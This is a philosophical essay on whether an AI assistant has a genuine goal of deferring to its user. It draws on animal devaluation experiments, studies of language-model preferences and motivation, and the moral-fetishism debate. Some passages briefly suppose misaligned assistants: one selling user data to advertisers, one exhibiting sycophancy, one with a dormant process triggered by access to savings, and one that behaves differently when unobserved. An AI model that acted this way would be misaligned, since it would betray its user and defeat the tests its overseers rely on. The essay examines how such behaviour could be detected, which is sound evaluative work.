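Thermostats show the same difference. Some have a dial that sets the temperature, so we can point to the part that stands for the goal. A cheap one might have a metal strip that always turns the heating on below 20 degrees, with no separate part for the goal. If we say that thermostats aim at anything, we would probably say that both aim at 20 degrees. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that thermostats and AI systems can have goals in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind, which lets researchers study those goals without first settling whether the system has desires.

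Ruth Millikan's work suggests that the wired design might not need a general goal. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), she described states that both represent how things are and direct what to do. When a hen finds food, her call both indicates where the food is and brings her chicks to it. The chicks don't have to combine a belief about food with a desire for it. In the same way, the assistant's representation that Ana wants less salt might also be an instruction to get her less salt.

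A chick that hears the call just comes, but the assistant has to represent many wishes that it should not act on. It may know that Ana's landlord wants her to move out, that Ana wanted a pony when she was six, and that she wants to cook tonight's dinner by herself. If every representation of a wish directed the assistant to fulfil it, the assistant would help the landlord get her out. Something must determine which wishes it acts on and how, so Millikan's states fit a simple assistant better than a fully general one.

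### A regress of rules

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) makes it harder for a representationalist to conclude that the assistant needs the explicit design. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a conclusion, Z, which follows from two premises, A and B. The Tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't yet accept that if they are true, Z must be true. Achilles adds this as a third premise, C. The Tortoise accepts C too, but asks why he should accept Z if A, B and C are true. Achilles adds another premise, and the Tortoise can go on like this forever. At some point a thinker has to move from premises to a conclusion without relying on a further premise that the conclusion follows.

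The explicit design has the same problem. The network represents that Ana's wishes are to be fulfilled and that she wants less salt, but those two representations could both be present without causing it to do anything. Adding a third, "if Ana's wishes are to be fulfilled and she wants less salt, get her less salt", would only postpone the problem. So the explicit design also depends on a connection that the network doesn't represent. Fodor accepted that the rules of a thinker's program could be built in, as long as the thinker explicitly represented the thoughts that the rules worked on.

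If the explicit design also needs a connection of this kind, perhaps the connection in the wired design can itself be the desire. A strict representationalist can use Carroll's story to argue the opposite. The Tortoise's mistake is to treat a rule of inference as one more premise. If a rule of inference isn't a belief, then perhaps the rule that takes the assistant from Ana's wishes to action isn't a desire.

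The comparison is imperfect. Any thinker needs some way of getting from premises to conclusions, whatever it believes, but nothing about thinking requires a system to go from "Ana wants less salt" to getting her less salt. The network that sells her information to advertisers starts from the same representation and acts differently, so the difference seems to be one of desire. Simon Blackburn similarly argued in *Practical Tortoise Raising* (1995) that, in practical reasoning, no set of premises will make an agent act unless something in the agent that isn't a premise moves it.

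Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's choice between brain states and representations therefore seems to leave out connections between representations. Such a connection can be a psychological cause without being a representation. Positing one also does more than restate the behaviour, since Block's machine could behave the same way without one.

### Many wants or one

On a strict reading of the representation requirement, the wired assistant has many particular desires but no de dicto desire that Ana get whatever she wants. It wants her to have low-salt soup on Monday and salty miso on Tuesday, but nothing in it represents her getting whatever she wants. Its deference is like the love of chocolate in Pineda-Oliva's example, which produces desires but is not itself a desire. On a looser reading, the connection between Ana's wishes and the assistant's desires is the general desire, because it creates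 each particular desire when Ana acquires a wish and removes it when she gives up that wish.

Chalmers's distinction between active and standing attitudes makes the looser reading more natural. Someone believes that Paris is the capital of France even when she is asleep and the belief is inactive. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's active attitudes would be in its passing activity and its standing attitudes in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The connection in the wired design is also in the weights. If a standing desire can be there too, the strict representationalist can't dismiss the connection just because no active state represents the goal that Ana's wishes be fulfilled. But Chalmers takes a standing attitude to be one that can become active, and a bare connection may never do so, a difference the strict representationalist could insist on.

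The two readings are easiest to separate when the assistant doesn't know what Ana wants. In the earlier example, it was 0.6 confident that she wanted A, and asking her first had a value of 0.9. Neither number was the value of her having A in particular. To choose well, the assistant had to compare how far each option would give Ana what she wanted, whatever that was. A network that actually makes this comparison has a state that varies with how well each option would fulfil her wish and that helps determine what the network does. Having such a state comes close to representing the general goal.

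Conflicting wishes are another reason to expect the assistant to represent the general goal, because a single scale for how well Ana's wishes are fulfilled would let it weigh an expensive lunch against a smaller food bill. The network might still work with shortcuts, but it would need more and more of them, just as the engineers' rule needed more and more patches. Full flexibility therefore makes it likely, but not certain, that the assistant represents the general goal. A representationalist who accepts step 2 of the argument has good reason to expect the explicit design, or something between the two designs.

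### Evidence of a represented goal

Whether we have found this representation depends on what representations are. Shea distinguishes instrumentalists, who think that to represent a goal is to display a certain pattern of behaviour, from realists, who think it requires a real internal state. The representation requirement adds a further test to the argument about the assistant only for realists. For instrumentalists, a system with full breadth and flexibility already meets the requirement, because it displays the pattern.

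A realist also has to check whether the assistant's representations of goals produce coherent behaviour. Shea points out that instrumentalists treat a coherent pattern of behaviour as part of having a goal, whereas a system could contain real representations of goals and still undermine itself. One part of the assistant might represent Ana's wish for an expensive lunch and order it, and another part might then represent her wish for a smaller bill and cancel the order. The assistant as a whole would be poor evidence for a general desire that her wishes be fulfilled.

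In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions on representation from different realist theories and argue that language models meet all of them. Most of their evidence concerns representations of facts, such as the positions of pieces in a board game. We would need different evidence to show that Ana's assistant represents the goal of fulfilling her wishes than to show that it represents the fact that she wants less salt.

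| Condition | Evidence for the fact | Evidence for the goal |
|---|---|---|
| It carries information | A state varies with how much salt she wants | A state varies with how well each option would fulfil her wishes |
| It has causal power | Changing the state changes how much salt the assistant thinks she wants | Changing the state changes what the assistant pursues in lunches, taxes and travel |
| It takes part in ordinary reasoning | The assistant infers that she would send back salty ramen | The state combines with beliefs about means to produce plans, and the assistant stops once it learns that she has what she wanted |
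| Its structure matches what it represents | States for different amounts of salt fall in the right order | States for different outcomes fall in the order in which Ana would rank them |
| A selection process produced it | Training kept the state because it helped to predict her requests | Training kept the state because it helped to fulfil her wishes |

We can't tell from information and structure that the assistant has the goal. The network that sells to advertisers might also track how well each option would fulfil Ana's wishes, and a malicious network might track this in order to choose the worst option. Those two networks would have a belief about her wishes, while the assistant has the goal of fulfilling them. To tell them apart, we have to find out what each network does with the state. This fits the idea of belief and desire boxes, in which the same representation can serve either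 attitude, but it means that even a representationalist has to identify a desire by how the representation connects to action.

That is a problem for one of the main methods of reading representations from a network. Researchers train a "probe", a separate program that predicts from the network's activity whether something is true. To train it, they need to know the right answers in advance. Chalmers notes that they can know the state of a game board, but that it isn't obvious how to extend the method to goals when we have no independent information about what the goals are. Engineers could train several networks to pursue different goals and use those goals as the right answers. But the networks might not acquire the intended goals, and the probe might learn to detect some other effect of the training.

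Changing the network's activity and seeing what happens would be more informative. This relies on what Chalmers calls a use principle, which says that what a state represents depends on the behaviour it drives. He also describes how easily we could misread the result. Researchers breaking down the activity of a language model from 2024 found a feature that was active when the model was being sycophantic, or flattering people to please them. Chalmers thinks the feature looks more like a disposition or a character trait than an explicit goal of being sycophantic, because someone can flatter people without having any concept of flattery. Similarly, if strengthening a "deference" feature in Ana's assistant made it more obliging, we would know that the feature affected deference, but not that it represented the fulfilment of her wishes.

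A better experiment would look for a change that made the assistant serve someone else, Ben, without altering what it believed about either person. If one small change redirected its lunches, its tax work and its silence about surprises at once, the network would have a separable state that determines whose wishes count. That would be strong evidence for part of the explicit design. Researchers would still need to check that the state concerned Ben's wishes and not, for example, his approval. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly suggest that chatbots' apparently inconsistent answers might come from one stable goal of pleasing the user.

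If no single change worked, the assistant might have the wired design or a large collection of separate rules. Goldstein and Levinstein mention research suggesting that one game-playing network combined a representation of the board with thousands of narrow rules for choosing moves, which they think may make its behaviour less psychological. Such a collection could serve Ana well in familiar situations. To distinguish the collection from a single flexible connection, we would have to change what the assistant's usual actions lead to and see whether it keeps performing them.

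## Evidence that separates a habit from a disposition aimed at a goal

Psychologists have run tests of this kind on rats for decades. When a lever delivers food, a rat may press it to get the food, or out of a habit of pressing whenever it sees the lever. Either would make the rat press while the food is welcome, so the experimenter makes the food unwelcome and lets the rat press again. The rat should now press less if it was pressing to get the food, and carry on if it was pressing out of habit.

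### Rats, levers and spoiled food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then taught one group to dislike the food it had worked for, and a control group to dislike the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, the first group pressed less than the second. Both groups had learned to dislike a food, so a general distrust of eating can't explain the difference. The result was the same whether the rats got the two foods on separate days or alternately within each session.

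No food arrived during the test. If it had, even a rat pressing out of habit would have tasted something nasty and gradually learned to stop. To stop without food, the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is disgusting.

*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, a study of how drugs affect habits, describes one such procedure. On each of three days, the rats received 40 free deliveries of the food, followed by an injection of either lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, or harmless saline. A day after the last injection, they had ten minutes with the lever and no food. The next day, they had 15 minutes in which pressing the lever produced food again, so the experimenters could confirm that the rats given lithium chloride had come to dislike it.

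The result often depends on how long the rats have trained. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with discovering that, once the food is devalued, rats press less after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training. Before the food is devalued, the pressing may look the same whether it is a habit or aimed at a goal.

In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats had two levers and two signals, and each signal indicated which lever would work. After the experimenters taught some of the rats to dislike the food, the rats still chose the right lever for each signal, and those that disliked the food pressed about as much as the others. They pressed less only when the food came back. These rats resembled the assistant with a fixed routine for every kind of wish, because they responded correctly to each signal without regard to what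 the response would now bring them. So showing that Ana's assistant does the right thing in many different situations doesn't establish that it has a goal.

According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, animals apparently perform goal-directed actions with a representation of the goal in memory, and habits without one. Representationalists will welcome this explanation, but the experiment directly shows only that the food's current value affects how much the rat presses. For an action-based theorist, that effect is already strong evidence that the rat wants the food.

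### Stored values and planning

Computer scientists have built learners that reproduce this contrast. Model-free learners store a number for each action that records how well things have gone after it. Model-based learners store a model of their surroundings, which records what each action leads to, and use it to work out how good an action is when they have to choose.

The simulated animal in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off* has to press a lever and then go to a food tray, where it gets a reward of 1. After the food has been poisoned, the reward is −1. Suppose a planner and a learner with stored values both finish training, then fall ill from the same food in a place with no lever or tray. Back at the lever, the planner works out that pressing leads to food in the tray, which is worth −1 if eaten and 0 if left. The best possible result of pressing is therefore 0, so the planner won't press if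 doing so takes any effort.

The other learner has a stored value of 1 for pressing and 1 for eating from the tray. It fell ill elsewhere, so neither number has changed, and it presses. It is slow to learn even if the food returns. Using the learning signal from the section on reward, with no discount for later rewards and a learning rate of 0.5, its first two attempts go like this:

- First press: δ = 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the value of pressing stays at 1.
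- First meal: δ = −1 − 1 = −2, so the value of eating falls from 1 to 0.
- Second press: δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, so the value of pressing falls from 1 to 0.5.

The learner lowers its stored values one step at a time, working back from the meal. After a nasty meal and a second press, it still gives pressing a positive value. An assistant that relied on stored values would have the same problem if a café closed. It would have a number recording that ordering there had gone well, but nothing to show that it went well because Ana got soup.

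Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, uses this distinction to separate kinds of agent. He argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those which search forward through a model are capable of what "may reasonably be called action for reasons". The café example shows the appeal of this view, because the planner orders from the café partly because doing so would get Ana her soup, and it chooses differently when that stops being true.

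But planning isn't enough to give the assistant the desire in the identity claim, since a system could plan just as carefully to get high ratings. A quick change of behaviour also doesn't always require planning. A network's stored tendencies can depend on everything in its input, including Ana's latest message. If training included many cases of people changing their minds about lunch, the network could have learned to go straight from "Ana now wants miso" to ordering miso, without working out what the order would lead to. To find out whether it is more flexible than that, testers would have to change something its training did not prepare it for.

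### Why people are hard to test

An experiment by Tricomi and colleagues seemed to show that people form habits as rats do. People pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of them until they were sick of it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, then raises doubts about the method.

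Three later studies failed to reproduce this. One was *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, in which de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) called their attempts "five failures". In two of the three studies, most people in both groups kept pressing for the snack after eating their fill. The researchers concluded that the task produced habits so readily that one day was enough.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected instead that many of these people still wanted the snack and could have been earning it for later, since they knew they wouldn't have to eat it straight away. Others might have pressed because they were bored or thought that earning more would count as doing well. All of them would have been pursuing a goal while appearing to act from habit.

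So Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money, and devalued one reward by making it a loss. Of the 107 people they analysed, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. The amount of training made no difference, and most people responded to the change in value. People who had misunderstood the instructions about the devalued reward were more likely to press for it. The researchers also reanalysed data from two of the earlier studies and found that people were more likely to keep pressing if the snack had lost less of its appeal.

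Experimenters can also keep the reward the same and change how the action affects the chance of getting it. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three experiments in which pressing a key first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. People who had trained for three days cut back on pressing as much as people who had trained less.

People may still have habits, even given this evidence. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people responded habitually when they had to answer quickly, but not when they had more time. A person may have a habit and be able to override it. The assistant might similarly order the usual soup when it has to answer at once, and think of the closed café only when its developers let it reason first.

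### The same test for deference

To test the assistant's deference, we would change what fulfils Ana's wish and see whether the assistant's behaviour follows. The rat experiment translates quite closely:

| Stage | Rat | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Establish the behaviour | Pressing brings pellets | Ordering soup at noon gives Ana what she wants |
| Change the value elsewhere | Pellets make the rat ill, with no lever present | A forwarded email on another subject mentions that Ana has gone off soup |
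| Run a control | A different food makes the rat ill | The email mentions that she has gone off a dish the assistant never orders |
| Test without feedback | The lever is there but no food comes | Noon arrives, and nobody comments on the order |
| Check the change | The rat refuses pellets | A separate copy, when asked, answers that Ana no longer wants soup |

The last stage is there because of what Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found in people. If the assistant orders soup because it missed the remark in the email, it is mistaken about what Ana wants and may still be trying to fulfil her wishes. If it knows that she no longer likes soup and orders it anyway, the ordering looks like a habit. The testers should question a copy of the assistant, because a question about soup might remind the original to change the order.

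An assistant could pass this test because it had learned to look up Ana's latest preference and order whatever it found. So testers also need to change the result of ordering. They might tell the assistant that the café's new driver can't find Ana's office, and see whether it sends the driver directions, chooses another café or orders as usual. It would be even better to make the assistant's usual help counterproductive, as the experimenters did when they made pressing a key reduce the chance of a reward.

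Another version would separate Ana's real wish from the wish she states. Suppose Ana asks for the chef's special because she thinks it is still lentil soup, but the assistant has seen today's menu and knows it is tripe. An assistant that serves her stated wish orders the special, while one that serves her real wish tells her about the tripe or orders the lentil soup. In the control, Ana sends the same message, but her earlier messages show that she likes the special whatever it is, so both assistants should order it. The control is needed because an assistant that queried every order of tripe would get the first case right without knowing anything about Ana.

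### Do language models work for what they prefer?

Researchers have begun to test whether a language model's apparent preferences affect how well it performs tasks. In earlier studies, models chose between many pairs of outcomes, and their choices formed consistent rankings. Some rankings were disturbing, such as those that placed people of some nationalities above others. If the models also worked to bring about the outcomes they ranked highly, the rankings would look much more like desires.

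In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first had seven models choose between outcomes of four kinds: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals of various species, and adopting various policies. From each model's choices they calculated a utility for every outcome, which is higher the more reliably the model picks that outcome over others. The utilities correctly predicted about 94% of the choices set aside for checking.

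They then gave the models four writing tasks: essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. They presented each task as a competition and told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models, which weren't told what either piece had been written for, judged each pair in both orders, and the majority decided which piece was better.

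With 75 comparisons for every combination of model, task and type of outcome, this made 8,400 pairs. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt to check that the models could write better or worse on these tasks and that the judges would notice. These were the overall results, leaving out ties:

| First version against second version | First version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
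| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Told to try harder against not told | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Offering the models what they preferred made no reliable difference overall, and Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable gain in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Telling the models to try harder produced a reliable gain in 25 of the 28. The effect was largest for essays, where the version written with encouragement won 84% of the time, and smallest for translations, where it won about 62%.

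The preferred side's win rate barely changed as the gap between the two utilities grew (slope 0.0040, 95% interval −0.0123 to 0.0203). If the preferred outcomes just weren't attractive enough, we would expect it to rise. In a separate analysis that adjusted for model, task and type of outcome, the win rate rose by 0.007 for each unit of utility (interval −0.018 to 0.032). The gaps ranged from about 0.3 to 4.2, so the top of that interval would still allow a difference of about 12 percentage points between the smallest and largest gaps. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is still possible, especially since more than half of the 8,400 pairs were ties.

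The models could also have been writing as well as they could, whatever the prize. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by comparing essays written for preferred outcomes with essays written under the ordinary prompt from the "try harder" experiment. The essays for preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of the time, although the models had beaten the ordinary prompt by much more when told to try harder. Letting the models reason before writing did not help either.

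Zhou and Ackerman conclude that this way of measuring preferences doesn't detect desires that motivate models the way similar preferences might motivate an animal. They leave open whether models have other desires, and they did not test the most capable models available. The models behaved like a rat that presses a lever just as much after its food has gone bad. Their writing didn't depend on the value of the promised outcome, so it probably wasn't aimed at that outcome. But the rat may be pressing for some other reason, and the models may have been writing to please whoever asked.

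### Deference or a response to cues?

Two readings of these results go further than Zhou and Ackerman do. The first is that the models act out of deference. A prompt urging the utmost care is evidence that the person wants an especially good essay, so the model provides one, whereas an offer to save giant pandas adds no evidence about how good an essay the person wants. On this reading, a model's own ranking of outcomes doesn't influence its work because training has made it serve other people's wishes.

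On the second reading, the models respond to cues. A phrase like "world-class essayist" presumably appears near better writing in the training text than "skilled essayist" does, so a model could write better after seeing the first phrase without working out what anybody wants.

The results for harmful outcomes are hard to explain on the first reading. Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose. Even with refusals excluded, the pieces written for these outcomes were worse than those written for no prize. A model that served only the person using it would have tried to win the competition for her. One could say that the model was also deferring to its developers, or to people in general, but we can describe almost any behaviour as deference if we choose whose wishes the model is serving after seeing what it does.

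The ordinary prompt is even harder for the first reading to explain. It already said that judges would pick the best essay and that winning would fund treatment at a children's hospital, so anyone could infer that the person wanted to win. A model that inferred this and was disposed to fulfil her wish should have done its best without being urged to. A defender of the first reading might reply that people usually want ordinary effort and length unless they ask for more, and the encouraged models did write about 17 more words per essay. But this reply seems weak when the essay is for a competition.

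Researchers could decide between the readings with devaluation tests in which a phrase takes the place of the lever. They would keep the phrase and change what it indicates. Suppose Ana explains that in her office, "take the utmost care" is a joke that means "dash something off". If the assistant responds to her wishes, the phrase should now make it write something quick and short, but if it responds to the phrase itself, it should still write something longer and more polished. The phrase could also appear inside a letter that Ana wants translated, where it expresses a wish of the letter's author and is not an instruction about the translation.

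### When reports match choices

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, conclude more positively that language models behave as if they have motivation. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 small tasks. The ratings were fairly stable when the researchers asked again. Coding tasks tended to score high, while tedious ones like counting to a billion scored low.

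In separate sessions, the researchers offered the models 1,500 pairs of tasks and told them to choose one task from each pair and do it. The higher a model had rated one task relative to the other, the more likely it was to choose that task. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task about 12 points higher on average. The ratings also correlated moderately (0.33 to 0.41) with how well the models did the tasks, as judged by another language model.

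These results don't contradict Zhou and Ackerman's, because the two groups varied different things. Nahum and colleagues compared different tasks, and a model might rate a task highly because it expects to do it well. A model can't finish counting to a billion, so its low rating, its decision to avoid the task and its poor performance could all have the same cause. When Nahum and colleagues asked the models to break down their ratings, one of the two factors they found combined mastery with lack of fear, which looks like a measure of expected ability. Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and varied only what success would bring, so differences in difficulty couldn't affect their comparison.

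The models also never had to act on their choices. Nahum and colleagues stopped them after they had announced and briefly explained a choice, before they began the task. So the match was between a number and a stated choice, even though the models had been told to do the task. A rat's lever pressing is evidence partly because the rat does some work for its food.

Another result suggests the models may have been describing what motivates people. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people how motivated a typical human or a typical AI system would be to do a sample of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated with both sets of answers, but slightly more strongly with the answers about humans. For example, the models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which participants expected of people but not of AI. A language model can learn from human writing that volunteering is rewarding.

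Nahum and colleagues did hold the task constant in one experiment, changing only a sentence placed before it. The model's work got worse when they told it that its effort would make no real difference and there was no point in trying hard. This decline fits the cue reading at least as well as the deference reading, because "there is no point in trying hard" is close to an instruction not to try. Sentences meant to raise motivation, such as a promise of $1,000, reliably raised the ratings but had mixed effects on performance. If the promise of money had consistently improved performance, that would have been better evidence of an aim, because the promise includes an outcome but no instruction about how hard to work.

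Apparent preferences may affect some kinds of behaviour and not others. Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Giving advice involves ranking options, so a model's advice will often reflect its preferences. That doesn't show that the model would do anything more to bring about the outcomes it recommends.

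### Changing the description and changing the network

An agent that wants a particular result should still choose it when the choice is described differently, provided the agent understands what each option would lead to. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested openly available models in a game where one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Most models chose nearly equal shares. But when the researchers presented the division as something like a currency exchange, the models shifted towards keeping more for themselves.

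The models may have had no settled aim of sharing equally, only a tendency to do so when a situation resembled a familiar test of fairness. Cook and colleagues found signs in the models' written reasoning that they recognised such games from the economic literature. Alternatively, the new description may have hidden the fact that another person would lose out, changing the models' beliefs but not their aim. As with the people who had eaten too many snacks, we need to check what the subject believes before we conclude anything about what it wants. For Ana's assistant, we could describe lunch as "procurement of a midday meal", confirm that it knows Ana will eat it, and see whether it still orders what she likes.

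Cook and colleagues also adjusted the models' internal activity along directions associated with particular behaviours, which shifted the models' choices towards larger payoffs. This worked better in the simple money-division game than in a simulated job search, where the model had to decide on one offer after another. The results give no evidence about whether a model has an internal state that tracks a user's wishes.

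An experiment on Ana's assistant would have to combine both methods. If researchers found the small change imagined in the last section, which makes the assistant serve Ben instead of Ana, they could make it and then let the assistant learn from a passing remark that Ben no longer likes soup. If the assistant stops ordering him soup and sends help with his taxes in a form he finds easier, the change has redirected a flexible disposition. If it keeps ordering soup despite knowing about the remark, the change may only have replaced Ana's name with Ben's in a set of fixed routines.

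### What finite testing leaves open

Full generality is much easier to refute than to confirm. A single case in which the assistant knows what Ana wants, could provide it, and knowingly does something else shows that its disposition has exceptions.

Even many passed tests support a much weaker conclusion. If the assistant's true failure rate is p, the probability that it passes N tests chosen independently and at random is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. So after 3,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the assistant fails in no more than about one case in a thousand. If it and its copies handle a million requests a day, a failure rate that low still allows up to about a thousand failures daily.

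Even this conclusion applies only to the kinds of case the testers sampled from. Full breadth also includes situations nobody has thought of and situations that would look very different from a test, such as one where the assistant believes no one will ever check its work. Testing a billion of the earlier example's 2<sup>100</sup> combinations of facts every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 0.03% of them.

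We need a reason to expect the untested cases to go like the tested ones, and the best place to find one is inside the network. We can know that a glass is fragile without hitting it, because we know what glass is made of and how similar glasses have broken. Likewise, if researchers found that the same internal process chose the assistant's lunches, its tax work and its silence about surprises, by comparing how well each option would fulfil Ana's wishes, then success in one area would be evidence about the others. If they found thousands of separate rules, success with lunches would be little evidence about taxes.

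An action-based theorist can accept all of this and still hold that the assistant's desire is its disposition, whatever produces it. She can't observe a disposition directly, so she has to infer what the assistant would do in cases that will never arise. For that, she needs to know about the mechanism as much as the representationalist does, but she treats it as evidence of the desire, while the representationalist treats it as part of the desire.

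An internal process that explains the assistant's deference in every tested case may not control its behavior in untested ones. The network could also contain a second process that stays inactive until, say, the assistant gains access to Ana's savings. To establish full generality, researchers would therefore have to find what produces the deference and show that nothing else in the network could override it.

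## The same dispute about morally good people

In the wired design, whenever Ana has a wish, a connection inside her assistant produces a desire to fulfil it. Representationalists can disagree about whether that connection is itself a desire. Moral philosophers have argued over a similar question about good people since Smith published *The Moral Problem*. A good person reliably comes to want to do whatever she judges to be right. Smith denied that a desire to do what is right explains this, although his own definition of desire seems to imply that she has that desire.

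### Smith's argument

In chapter 3, Smith imagines someone who has always voted libertarian. Bosco (2025), in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, calls him Sean. A friend persuades Sean that it would be right to vote for the social democrats. Because he is good and strong-willed, he now wants to vote for them and no longer wants to vote libertarian. Smith calls it a "striking fact" that good people's motivation follows their moral judgements so reliably.

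Internalists explain this by a necessary connection between moral judgement and motivation. In Smith's version, someone who judges that an act is right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational, for example because of apathy or weakness of will. Externalists think the connection depends on something besides the judgement, usually a separate desire. They believe a rational person could be an amoralist, someone who sincerely judges that an act is right but has no motivation to do it.

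Smith argued that externalists can't give a good account of the separate desire. "Sean desires to do what is right" has two readings:

- De re: for some act x, Sean judges that x is right, and he desires to do x.
- De dicto: Sean desires that, for every act x, if x is right then he does x.

Before the conversation, Sean had a de re desire to vote libertarian, which can't explain why he now wants to vote for the social democrats. His de dicto desire to do whatever is right can explain it, because he had that desire all along. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, points out that this must be a desire to do every right act. If Sean wanted only to do some right act or other, he could satisfy that desire by returning a library book and then vote however he liked.

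But Smith thinks the de dicto desire gives a false picture of good people, who care about honesty, justice and their friends for their own sake. If Sean's only basic moral desire were to do what is right, he would want to help a friend only because helping was right. Smith calls this "a fetish or moral vice". He borrows an example from Bernard Williams, in which a man can save either his wife or a stranger. If the man wants to save his wife only because he believes it is right, he has "one thought too many".

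On Smith's own explanation, someone who judges an act to be right believes, roughly, that she would want to do it if she were fully rational. Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, quotes his comparison of two people who both believe this about the same act, though only one of them wants to do it. Smith says that the one who wants to do it has the more coherent mind, even if her belief is false. So a rational person, who is disposed towards coherence, will tend to acquire the desires that fit her judgements. Sean can then want to vote for the social democrats because of what makes it right, such as the help they would give the poor, without first wanting to do whatever is right.

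### Is it a fetish?

Many of Smith's critics defend the de dicto desire. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replied in 1999 that externalists don't have to make it the good person's only basic concern. According to Bosco, she adds that a concern that begins as a way of being moral can later operate on its own. *Externalism, motivation, and moral knowledge* likewise allows that a virtuous person can also care directly about justice.

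A de dicto desire can also motivate someone to act rightly when their other concerns don't. Lillehammer describes a woman who has grown tired of her husband and meets someone charming at a party. She judges that an affair would be wrong because it would hurt her husband, but at the moment she is indifferent to his feelings. Her standing desire to do what is right stops her. Jonas Olson (2002) called this kind of desire a "safety device" and gave the example of inviting a self-absorbed friend to a party only because it would be wrong to make him so sad by leaving him out.

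In another of Lillehammer's cases, a father learns that his son is a murderer. He judges that he should tell the police, knowing that the state will execute his son. Surely we don't think he would be a better man if he wanted to tell them for its own sake.

These cases show that the de dicto desire needn't be a vice in someone who also has other concerns, but they don't show that it explains every change of moral motivation. In Strandberg (2007), *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation*, a woman won't give money to beggars because she thinks they will spend it on drugs. She then learns that they won't, judges that it is right to give, and wants to do so. A desire to help people in need is enough to explain her new motivation, because only her belief about what helps them has changed.

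Her desire concerns a type of act rather than a particular act, so it doesn't fit the de re formula neatly. *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right* uses a third, "non-specific" reading from the linguist Janet Fodor that could cover it. On this reading, roughly, she wants to do some act or other of a kind that is in fact right, without thinking of it as right.

The hard cases are those where someone changes her mind about what *makes* acts right. Suppose the woman used to think that acts were right if they made people self-reliant, and now thinks they are right if they relieve need. Strandberg suggests that she may already have wanted to relieve need, and that desire can then explain the change in her motivation. But if she had no such desire, the externalist may have to appeal to a de dicto desire. Smith's argument is strongest in this case, but the de dicto desire also seems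 least like a vice here. As Lillehammer says of a man who comes to believe that morality requires him to sacrifice everything, we can forgive him if he doesn't care about this directly at first.

Philosophers now also use the fetishism charge in a debate about moral worth. Lerm (2024), in *What is moral fetishism?*, describes two rival views of what makes an act praiseworthy. On one view, which goes back to Kant, the person must do it because it is right. On the other, she must do it for the reasons that make it right. The two sides disagree about how much credit the de dicto desire deserves, so both can assume that some people have one.

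### Dispositions that produce desires

James Dreier tried to avoid the de dicto desire without accepting internalism. In *Dispositions and Fetishes* (2000), he described a "morally suggestible" person, who is disposed to acquire a new desire for anything she comes to believe is right. Bosco reports that Dreier thought this disposition differed from the de dicto desire because the desires it produces are not instrumental. A man with only the de dicto desire wants to help his friend as a way of doing right, whereas the suggestible person wants to help her friend for its own sake.

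Bosco argues, however, that the model fails when a person is uncertain about what is right. For example, someone who acquires desires only from settled moral beliefs may have no motive to find out what to believe. Dreier therefore preferred a second-order desire, a desire to desire to do what is right.

Zhang (2021), in *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation*, explains how this works. Someone who wants a rewarding career may go into medicine and come to care about relieving her patients' pain. She could achieve her original aim only by acquiring other aims. Similarly, in Dreier's example, David judges that it is right to stop using chimps in medical research. His second-order desire gives him a desire to stop, which then operates by itself and leads him to look for substitutes. Dreier says that David desires to stop, not to stop *so long as it is right*.

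This independence saves David from the charge of fetishism, but it makes Sean harder to explain. If Sean's desire to vote libertarian came from a second-order desire in the same way and now operates by itself, it is unclear why it disappears when he changes his mind. Dreier could say that the second-order desire also removes old desires that no longer fit Sean's judgements. But then Sean wants to vote libertarian only as long as he judges it right, which seems close to the condition Dreier wanted to leave out.

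Dreier's best answer is probably to distinguish causes from reasons. A woman may stop loving a friend after years of living far away from him, though she never loved him *for* living nearby. In the same way, David's judgement may sustain his desire without being his reason for sparing the chimps. The particular desires would then depend on the general one without being instrumental to it.

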